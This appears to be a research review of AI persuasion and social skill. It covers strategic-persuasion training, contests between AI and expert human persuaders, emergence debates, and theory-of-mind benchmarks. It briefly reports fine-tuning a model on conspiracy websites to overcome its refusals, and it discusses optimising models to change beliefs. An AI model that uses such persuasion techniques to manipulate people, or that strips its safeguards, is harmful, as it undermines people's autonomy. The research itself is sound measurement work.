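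Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a model to choose what information to reveal. They based the task on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In the theory's standard example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only when guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor who reveals everything wins 30% of cases. Suppose the prosecutor instead commits to an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A defendant it points to is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts, and the prosecutor wins 60% of cases. Nobody has lied, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works. Choosing what to reveal is also the skill that o3 lacked in Moore and colleagues' game.

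Cheng and You trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to persuade a somewhat larger Llama. The listener rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7, and the persuader's reward was the increase in that rating. Three rounds of persuasion raised the rating by an average of 0.21 points before training and 0.38 after, close to the 0.44 that a Llama with 70 billion parameters achieved without this training. DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model, achieved 1.27, also without this training.

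The trained model also did better with listeners it hadn't practised on, so it hadn't just learned one listener's quirks. But the choice of listener mattered far more than the training. The untrained persuader moved the Llama listener by 0.21 points and a Mistral listener by 1.34. When simulated listeners differ this much, a gain of 0.17 points with one of them is weak evidence that the trained model would be better at persuading people. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to read transcripts and judge whether the listener's changes of mind were reasonable, but didn't measure whether the trained model could persuade people.

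The persuader that Liu and colleagues trained also kept its advantage with unfamiliar listeners, but these were all language models too.

Developers can use the same approach for other social skills, as long as they can score the result. They could reward an AI negotiator for the price it gets from a simulated buyer, or an AI companion for making a simulated user feel better. A program can check the price, but another model has to judge how the simulated user feels. Training on that score might teach the companion to give replies that a model rates as comforting, which may not be what a grieving person needs.

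Dalmiere and colleagues measured their results on people, who read short texts on ten political issues. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained it first on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed people's opinions more than the other. Like reinforcement learning, this last stage, called preference optimization, teaches the model to favor what worked.

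Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change in opinion by 73% compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimisation added almost nothing, perhaps because its training pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the previous stage.

The 73% seems to conflict with the 2025 study, in which imitating successful conversations didn't help. The different starting models probably explain this. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models that could already hold a sensible conversation, whereas a model that has just been trained on text from conspiracy websites has a lot of room to improve. Dalmiere and colleagues also found GPT-4's texts no more persuasive than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with the larger experiment in which single messages from a GPT-4 model clearly changed people's opinions. Their study is therefore weak evidence about how much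 either kind of training could add to a good model.

Large collections of real reactions might replace some of the missing practice. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which Singh and others searched 180 million promotional tweets for pairs by the same author that were similar in meaning and close in time but had very different numbers of likes. They collected 1.57 million examples of a better and a worse way to say something without running any experiments, though a like doesn't show that anybody changed their mind.

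More realistic simulated listeners would make a bigger difference. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares how beliefs shift during a conversation in people and in simulations. Ordinary language models playing the listener scored 64 for resemblance to people, while a human reference scored 80. A simulation that kept an explicit record of the listener's beliefs and updated it after each message using the rules of probability scored 81.

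Simulated listeners may reproduce the usual pattern of belief changes but may not predict which argument will move a particular person. To find out, researchers could train a persuader on these listeners, then test it and an untrained copy on people. If most of the gain carried over to people, models could practise persuasion at computer speed, and lack of practice would no longer be a strong reason to expect their social skill to lag behind their skill in mathematics and code.

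## AI against expert human persuaders

Expert human persuaders are no longer ahead of AI in text, though they should be if a lack of practice with people were holding AI back. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with crowd workers, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans when there were no limits on how much or how fast it could write.

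### How AI caught up

A few years earlier, IBM's Project Debater, a system built to debate people, could not match the rhetoric of professional debaters. Its developers described the system in *Nature* in 2021.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was already about as good as experts at writing single persuasive messages. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested its messages on polarized American political issues against those of human persuasion experts, in an experiment with 4,955 people. GPT-4 rivalled the experts overall and beat them on some issues. Telling it to imitate the language and beliefs of a political party made no significant difference.

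In the 2025 debate trial by Salvi and colleagues, people argued with either GPT-4 or another person about political and social questions. FBK Magazine, published by one researcher's institute, reports that when GPT-4 had a little personal information about its opponent, it was more convincing in 64.4% of the cases where one side clearly did better, compared with 50% for an even match. Without that information, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human, according to a news article quoted in Slashdot's *AI is More Persuasive Than People in Online Debates*. Participants recognised the chatbot about three times out of four, so recognising it evidently didn't fully protect them from being persuaded.

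UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an early, much smaller experiment in which 33 people were asked to pretend they were considering a change such as going vegan or buying an electric car. GPT-4 persuaded them more than human persuaders did on every topic. It also made more arguments and wrote more, which may help explain its advantage, while the humans were better at asking questions.

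These results are consistent with each other if AI's advantage depends on how much it can write in the time available. An expert can take as long as she needs to compose a single message, but in a live conversation she has to type while the other person waits.

### The 2026 contest

Hackenburg and colleagues used ten British policy proposals, such as raising the state pension age and keeping the monarchy. They didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They told all the AI models to provide information, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 study.

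The researchers recruited three groups of skilled human persuaders. The first came from a four-round tournament with 1,154 crowd workers, roughly the best tenth of whom were invited to compete against AI. The second was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to AI. The third was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, half of whom had held roughly 10,000 or more persuasive conversations in their careers.

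| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The difference between an ordinary person and an elite debater was 3.6 percentage points, smaller than the difference between an elite debater and AI.

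A few people could be as good as AI even if the average persuader is not, so the researchers estimated each persuader's effect separately. They had 318 estimates for 275 people, because some debaters competed twice. The highest estimate was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 pp below AI's. To allow for luck, the researchers adjusted extreme results towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three persuaders scored significantly above AI, but about 16 would have done so by chance if all the persuaders had been exactly as good as AI.

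AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In the first two experiments, people were less likely to drop out after talking to AI, which could have distorted the comparison, but AI stayed ahead even when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

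The contest's main limitation is that everyone had to type. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they can build rapport and watch how someone reacts. Their result shows that AI is better than they are at persuading strangers in a chat window, which is much closer to a language model's normal work than to a canvasser's.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

People often improve by studying the machine that beat them, as board game players have, so the researchers invited the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

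The 43 who returned wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which could be chance (95% interval: −0.5 to 2.5). A debater who trained this way for a year instead of eight hours might gain more. But much of what debaters could learn from the AI was to say more, and typing speed limits how much a person can say.

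In the same experiment, the researchers also tested AI at human speed. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second. This time, the researchers held AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds a reply. Models don't reliably obey word limits, so the researchers reset the target every day. If a model's average length was above the debaters', they asked it for shorter replies until the averages matched.

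Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 pp, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Removing the limits raised AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp. Conversations averaged 6.4 turns with the slowed AI and 6.5 with the ordinary one, so people leaving sooner doesn't explain the lost lead.

This is the best evidence about where the lead comes from, because the researchers assigned people to the fast or slow AI at random. But they limited speed and length together, so it can't separate the two effects. Length probably matters more, because a 50-word reply gives the listener the same information whether it arrives instantly or after a minute and a half, although the wait may be irritating.

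### Is it the facts or the amount of text?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than humans because it gives people more information. The ordinary AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. The logarithm of the number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between AI and humans.

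People's ratings of their conversation partners fit this explanation. When the researchers slowed the AI, its ratings for argument strength and for how much people learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while ratings for how well people felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only six or seven. People also found the slowed AI more human, but this didn't make up for the missing information. AI's lead was bigger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 pp) than among those who knew more (5.4 pp), as expected if AI persuades by telling people things they didn't know.

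The correlation is less impressive than it looks, though. It compares group averages, and those two experiments had only four human groups, so a high R² is easy to get. The number of claims also wasn't randomly assigned, so a persuader may have made more claims because the listener was already interested.

The coached debaters' performance is also hard to explain by the number of claims they made. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The slowed AI made about 12 and did no better than they did. However, the two wrote similar amounts of text. Multiplying average message length by average number of turns gives roughly 290 words per conversation for the coached debaters and 330 for the slowed AI, compared with about 1,900 for the ordinary AI.

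The total amount of relevant text may matter more than the number of facts in it, or perhaps the debaters got more out of each fact by explaining it better. Either way, most of AI's lead comes from producing more text in the same time. Under equal limits, these models were about as persuasive as coached debaters, which is a high standard but not superhuman.

Producing claims quickly doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

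### Raising money

In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers knew the cause well, since their firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, AI increased the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence. In that version, AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more. A later version raises AI's lead over the canvassers from 10.8 to 14.7 pence and describes AI as more than three times as effective as they were.

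The researchers had told Claude to use one strategy, explaining what a donation achieves in practice. But participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive methods they were asked about. The biggest difference was in helping people form a definite plan to give, followed by building up from small commitments to larger ones.

This result partly addresses the worry that AI changes what people say but not what they do. It also makes AI's success harder to attribute to political knowledge, because the canvassers had spent years on this subject. But the sum was tiny, and participants had only just received the money. Getting someone to set up a monthly payment from their own bank account would be a better test of professional skill.

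### How much of the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuasive effect of talking to AI fell from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 points after a median of ten months, or about 15% of the original effect. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

From these figures, the effect appears to fade quickly at first and then much more slowly. If it had kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, a 12.9 pp effect would have been about 0.001 pp after ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, and the people who answer a survey ten months later may not be typical of all participants.

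How much the decline to 1.9 percentage points matters depends on how long the persuader needs the effect to last. An election campaign would lose most of the effect if it talked to voters ten months before polling day, but would keep most of it if it talked to them in the final week. A fraudster or a charity may need the effect to last only until the person has sent the money.

If human and AI persuasion fade at the same rate, AI's 4.6 pp lead over elite debaters would also shrink, to about 0.7 pp after ten months. But human persuasion could fade more slowly or more quickly than AI persuasion. Listeners might remember one good argument from a debater for longer than thirty facts from an AI, or they might forget the debater and remember a few of the facts.

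### Did newer models do better?

The six models in these experiments don't show a clear improvement from one generation to the next. Import AI lists the two versions of Claude Opus first and the other four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20) as one group behind them, although GPT-4o is by far the oldest of the six.

AI's average effect was also flat across the experiments. Adding AI's lead to the human effects in the table puts it at about 12.9 pp in the first experiment, 13.8 in the second and 12.8 in the third, and the researchers found no meaningful differences between the experiments. The third used only three of the six models, so the comparison is not a clean test of progress over the seven months. The results still make a large jump during that time unlikely, at least among the models tested.

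Throughput may explain the lack of progress. GPT-4o could already write several hundred relevant words in a few seconds, and writing faster doesn't make a newer model more persuasive, because people can't read any faster. Newer models also have broader knowledge and better reasoning, but that may add little when GPT-4o could already produce plenty of relevant arguments about the British monarchy.

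### A lead built on throughput

Throughput also affects how suddenly AI overtook people. Nobody has tested older models in the same contest, but the two versions of GPT-4o in the 2025 study allow a rough estimate. If their effects (8.6 and 11.8 pp) were comparable with those in the table, GPT-4o would have gone from about level with the elite debaters to well ahead of everybody in less than eight months. The issues and control groups were different, so the dates are only a guess.

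The range of human skill was fairly narrow. The coached debaters were 5.0 pp more persuasive than random laypeople. Growth in compute alone might add 1.1 pp a year, which would close a gap of that size in about four and a half years. One update to GPT-4o produced a gain more than half as large as the gap. AI could therefore go quickly from ordinary human skill to better than any human without a jump that AI Impacts would count as a discontinuity.

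But AI didn't have to learn much of its lead gradually. Computers have always produced text faster than people. That speed was useless for persuasion while the text was incoherent or off topic, and became useful once models could hold a sensible conversation. This looks like the jump people expect when an AI system gains a missing ability and can suddenly use its other strengths. However, it can happen only once, and it has already happened for typed conversation.

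Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* argues the opposite, that AI is likely to become even more persuasive because it wins through knowledge and speed, which are both improving all the time. This is plausible for knowledge but seems wrong for speed, because replies already arrive in under a second and making them faster would add almost nothing.

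More text could still help, but the returns diminish. An increase from about 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 pp. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, the next 4.2 pp would require another threefold increase, to about 114 claims. The ordinary AI averaged about one claim every 52 words, so 114 claims would take about 5,900 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take 25 minutes, compared with eight minutes for the 1,900 words that the AI wrote in these experiments. The 4.2 pp after that would take well over an hour of reading.

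A model could use fewer words per claim. The slowed AI made one claim every 27 words, and at that rate 114 claims would take about 13 minutes to read. But the slowed AI's claims were less persuasive on average than the debaters' claims, so a list of bare facts might be much less persuasive than this arithmetic suggests.

If there is such a limit, it comes from the listener's time and patience, and a larger model wouldn't remove it. Choosing facts better might get around it. An AI that knew which three of its 37 claims would matter to a particular person could persuade her in a few sentences. The slowed AI in these experiments evidently couldn't do that well enough to beat a coached debater. This kind of progress would show up first in contests that hold AI and humans to the same length and speed, where AI and the best humans are currently level.

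People outside an experiment may also read much less than paid participants. A voter who reads only the first 50 words of each reply would get about as much from the fast AI as participants got from the slow one, and a good human debater might persuade that voter just as well.

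## What tests of theory of mind and emotional skill show

A persuader has to understand a listener to pick the few facts that will matter to them. Persuasion experiments measure this understanding only indirectly, so researchers have also given language models tests of theory of mind and emotional intelligence. Scores on some of these tests have jumped from one model to the next, but the way researchers mark a test can produce a jump without any sudden progress in the skill.

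### How marking can create a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance.

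*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 1% in a model with 6 billion parameters to 8% in one with 13 billion and 80% in one with 175 billion.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing marking produces most of these jumps. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right, so a model can improve a lot before its score rises. Suppose a test gives credit only for getting ten items right in a row, and the model's errors are independent.

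| Accuracy on each item | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Between the second row and the fourth, accuracy on each item rises by 15 percentage points and the test score by 49. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, computer scientist Andrew Ng retells the argument and compares such a test to a combination lock.

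The same arithmetic removes the jump in scores on addition problems. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Digit accuracy rose about 19 percentage points per doubling in model size between the first two models and 13 points per doubling after that, so progress slowed.

Berti and colleagues point out that a few tasks, such as writing words in the phonetic alphabet, still showed a sharp rise when researchers gave partial credit. They also question whether the smoother measures are any good. For example, a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

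Later work has found jumps that remain under better scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues followed three models through training. On two exam-style tests of knowledge, the models did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The turning point remained when the researchers measured the probability each model gave to the right answer.

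*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers an explanation consistent with both gradual improvement and jumps. Researchers trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. Near the size where a skill appears, the runs split into clear successes and clear failures, even on a continuous measure. As the models got larger, however, the share of successes rose smoothly. A company that trains one very large model sees only one outcome, so it may see a jump even if the odds of success were improving gradually.

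Jumps also seem to be rare across large numbers of models. Sun and Wang examined two collections, of 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of their twelve tests, according to Berti and colleagues. An average can also mislead by suggesting a jump. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes multiple-choice tests on which easy and hard questions show opposite trends as models grow, so the total score can stay flat for a while and then seem to rise suddenly.

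Ng concludes that if AI ever learns to deceive people, we will see it coming well in advance. That follows only if someone is measuring the individual steps, because when a fraud needs ten things to go right, its success rate can jump even if the AI improves gradually at each one.

### Did theory of mind appear suddenly?

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models as their language improved. An assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote 40 new false-belief tasks, so the models he tested couldn't have memorised them. According to *Social Intelligence and Human-AI Collaboration*, an online overview of the field, smaller and older models solved none of the tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) solved 20%, and GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%, about as many as a six-year-old child.

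Kosinski gave a model credit for a task only if it solved all eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true. If errors were independent, a model that solved 20% of tasks would be getting 82% of versions right, and one that solved 75% would be getting 96% right. A fairly modest improvement on individual versions could therefore explain most of the leap, almost exactly as in the table's example.

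The strictness was justified because easier tests had given a very flattering picture of models' abilities. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites an earlier result by Kosinski, in which a GPT-3.5 model scored 93%, comparable to a nine-year-old.

The psychologist Tomer Ullman showed how fragile such results were. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and believes the label. Ullman made small changes that remove the false belief, such as making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed the original tasks but often failed the altered ones, which suggests that it had learned the usual answers to such puzzles.

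GPT-4 did better on a broader set of tests. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared it with people on tasks from earlier psychological research. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it matched people on tests of false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal language.

All these models have since been replaced, and newer ones pass the classic tests easily. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. Nearly every answer to the Sally-Anne stories was correct. The models also solved most of the new versions of Ullman's alterations, which the researchers wrote in case the models had seen the published ones.

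Almost all the models still failed on two kinds of alteration. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and called this a classic false-belief task. De Haan and colleagues think only someone who pictures the room would easily spot the catch, presumably because the flower is in plain view when Adu returns. Ullman's objection therefore still applies, but to far fewer cases.

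### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

A model that passes a false-belief test may not use the same inference to predict or judge behaviour. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, which language models helped write and people checked. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50% on average.

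The researchers have since added newer models. These are some of the results, in rough order of release.

| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
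| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Many of these scores are far below what guessing would produce, so the models are making a consistent mistake. They seem to answer as if the character knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep his distance and call animal control.

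The table contains some of the best evidence for the view that social skill will lag. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, models became much better at mathematics and programming, but their accuracy in predicting behaviour rose only from 63.0% to 64.4%.

The gap may be easy to close, though. When Gu and colleagues put the first question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o improved a lot on behaviour, to 82.8%, but reached only 42.2% on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state had almost no effect on accuracy.

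Claude 3.5 Sonnet evidently had the relevant knowledge but failed to recognize that it applied. A training method that corrected this failure could raise models' scores by tens of points in one step, but it could do so only once.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß found a similar pattern in three small open models (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026). A reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but lowered the model's accuracy in judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

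Their results also give a reason for caution when comparing scores from different laboratories. Gu and colleagues had tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same three questions and got 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6%, while Saxena and colleagues got 99.4%, 28.9% and 26.2%. The 28-point gap on the third question is larger than most of the gaps between model generations. The two teams probably prompted the model and read its answers differently.

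### Where the models of 2026 stand

Some of the newest results come from HopToM, a test built around beliefs about beliefs (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Belief Nesting*). A first-order question asks where Amy thinks the cake is, while a fourth-order question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is.

In 2024, Street and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched adults on higher-order questions overall and beat them at the sixth order. But a fourth-order question, which names four people, may not take four steps of reasoning. If all four watched an object being moved for the last time, the answer is just where it went. A study by You and colleagues examined an older test called Hi-ToM and found that only 2.5% of its fourth-order questions depended on four separate events. In 85% of them, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's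 real location. The study didn't cover the test that Street and colleagues used, which may not have the same weakness.

In HopToM, every extra layer depends on a different event, and the model must write its answer instead of choosing from a list.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 58.5% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% | 21.5% |
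| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 17.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |

These scores are lower than the near-perfect ones on older tests, but the questions are harder and the researchers asked for direct answers, without step-by-step reasoning. People also did poorly in a small pilot, getting 33.3% of the questions right overall and about 9% at the fourth and fifth orders. They couldn't reread the stories while answering, whereas models could refer to the full text, so the comparison doesn't show that models understand people better than humans do.

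Fifth-order questions probably don't matter much for social skill, since most people get through life without answering them. The drop from first order to second is more worrying, because anybody who negotiates or keeps a secret has to think about what one person believes another believes. Claude Opus 5.5 got only a third of the second-order questions right.

Some of the difficulty is in keeping track of who knows what. You et al. had the models list who saw each event and who knew that they saw it, then used an ordinary program to work out the answer. With this method, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy on the fifth-order questions about written stories was 90%, compared with 44% when it reasoned step by step. An AI product could already include such a program, so a model's score on its own can understate what a system built around it could do.

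### Does thinking for longer help?

Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, which has brought large gains in mathematics and code. The evidence is mixed on whether social skill has made similar gains.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, a broad test of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. On ToMATO, which uses conversations between characters, they did worse in every pairing. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 74.9%, while its non-reasoning relative DeepSeek-V3 scored 78.2%. On Hi-ToM, the reasoning models lost more comparisons than they won, and o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest.

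Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts models' performance on complex social tasks, but part of the effect may come from their set-up. Where they could, they limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM cluster at responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or around 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, so some of those responses may have hit the limit before the model reached an answer. When the researchers made the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B stop thinking after 1,500 tokens and answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. The improvement could have come from shorter deliberation or from no longer hitting the limit before answering.

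DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did much better on Hi-ToM when the multiple-choice options were removed. Their written reasoning suggests that, with the options present, they looked for the best fit instead of following the story.

De Haan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching Claude's reasoning on and off. Claude earned 71% of the available marks on the altered false-belief stories with reasoning and 50% without it. On stories with several layers of intention, it scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without. Reasoning didn't help with the two alterations that nearly every model failed. The researchers think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding.

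The SimpleToM results are also inconclusive. The two best models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, reason at length, but so do o1 and GPT-5, which were no better than GPT-4.5 at predicting behaviour. Raising o1's reasoning effort added only 1.4 points. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) also cites work by Lupu and colleagues in which reasoning models did worse than older ones on theory-of-mind versions of cognitive science experiments.

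Extra thinking probably helps most with social problems that require keeping track of details, such as who saw what and when. It helps less when the model has to notice that someone's ignorance matters, because a model can reason at length without considering this. For example, when told to think step by step about the snake, GPT-4o carefully described the danger but still answered that the neighbour would call animal control.

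### Tests of emotional skill

By 2025, language models scored higher than the average person on standard tests of emotional intelligence. Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4 and o1, five tests that psychologists use on people. Some questions ask for the best way to react in a difficult situation, such as when a colleague has taken credit for someone's idea. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original studies.

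Even when a person knows the best reaction, anger or embarrassment can make it hard to carry out. A model doesn't have that problem in the same form, but it may correctly describe what psychologists recommend for an angry colleague and still fail to detect that the person typing to it is angry.

In EQ-Bench, which Samuel Paech introduced in 2023, models read a dialogue and rate how strongly a character would feel each of several emotions. Across models, EQ-Bench scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If emotional understanding follows general ability that closely, it should improve at about the same pace, without a separate jump or lag. But a correlation that high may also mean the test measures little beyond general ability. A later version of EQ-Bench uses role-played conversations judged by another model, so its scores aren't comparable with the original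 ones.

### What changes in a live interaction

Multiple-choice questions leave out much of the social work that a conversation requires. They give the model the relevant facts, make clear that someone's beliefs or feelings are at issue, and list the possible responses. In a conversation, the model has to work all this out for itself. What it says also changes what the other person does next, which doesn't happen with a character in a test question. For example, someone who feels patronised may stop answering.

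SOTOPIA, from 2023, was an early test of interaction. It gives two characters private goals, such as getting a good price or keeping a secret, lets them talk, and has a model judge the result. On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 achieved its goals less often than people did. A successor, SocialVeil, adds ambiguity and cultural misunderstandings, which make models do noticeably worse.

In *Know Your Place* (2026), Tian, Xing and colleagues tested whether models adapt to a person when nobody has told them whom they are talking to, which SOTOPIA does not test. They rewrote 500 neutral Chinese questions in the voices of eight kinds of people, including a panicking novice and an angry boss. Six models answered each question twice, once with no guidance and once with a description of the person and advice on how to respond. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

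Most answers scored 1 or 2 without guidance and 4 or 5 with it. For the angry boss, guidance raised scores by 1.8 to 3.1 points, depending on the model. Without it, the models tended to give him long, defensive explanations. Llama-3.1-70B and Grok-4, whose training data was mostly English, showed similar failings.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. The guidance told the models which strategy to use, and the judge was given a description of the same kind of person, so the models had something close to the marking scheme when they wrote the second set of answers. The judge's assessments are also questionable. In the paper's main illustration, a frightened user says that their heart is stopping. The supposedly better answer tells them that they won't die and are only anxious, which is warmer but could be dangerous.

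Still, the pattern matches SimpleToM. In both cases, models did much better once somebody had pointed out what mattered about the other person. A test where this is always pointed out will overstate how well models do with people who don't point it out.

Tests in which a model has to act can rank models differently again. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can give someone a particular belief by planning and acting instead of talking. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5's success rate was 25 percentage points higher than people's, Claude Opus 4.1's was 18 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was not significantly different. Claude 3 Haiku almost never succeeded, though it had answered 87% of SimpleToM's questions about what people know correctly. Success here probably takes several correct steps in a row, so gradual improvement at each step may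 be enough to move models from almost never succeeding to succeeding most of the time.

### Is any series long enough to reveal a jump?

AI Impacts' method requires a rate of past progress, and few social tests have enough earlier results to show one. On SimpleToM's first question, GPT-3.5 scored 36.5% and GPT-4 scored 96.6%. There are no earlier scores to establish a trend, and GPT-4's score left hardly any room for improvement.

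The best candidate for a jump is o1-preview, which scored 59.5% on judging behaviour a few months after GPT-4o scored 15.3%. The scores of OpenAI's models on that question had been falling until then, so there is no earlier rate of progress for estimating how many years of improvement the gain represents. OpenAI's next model, o1, scored 32.5%, losing more than half of the gain. The jump is therefore more likely to reflect a quirk of one model's training than an advance in the field.

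ToMBench comes closer to providing a usable series of scores over time. GPT-4 scored about 75%, and Gong and colleagues later measured 79.7% for GPT-4o and 81.8% for o3, compared with 85.4% for people. Scores therefore rose by roughly 3 points a year over two years. The rate is approximate because different teams took the measurements, but the improvement looks gradual.

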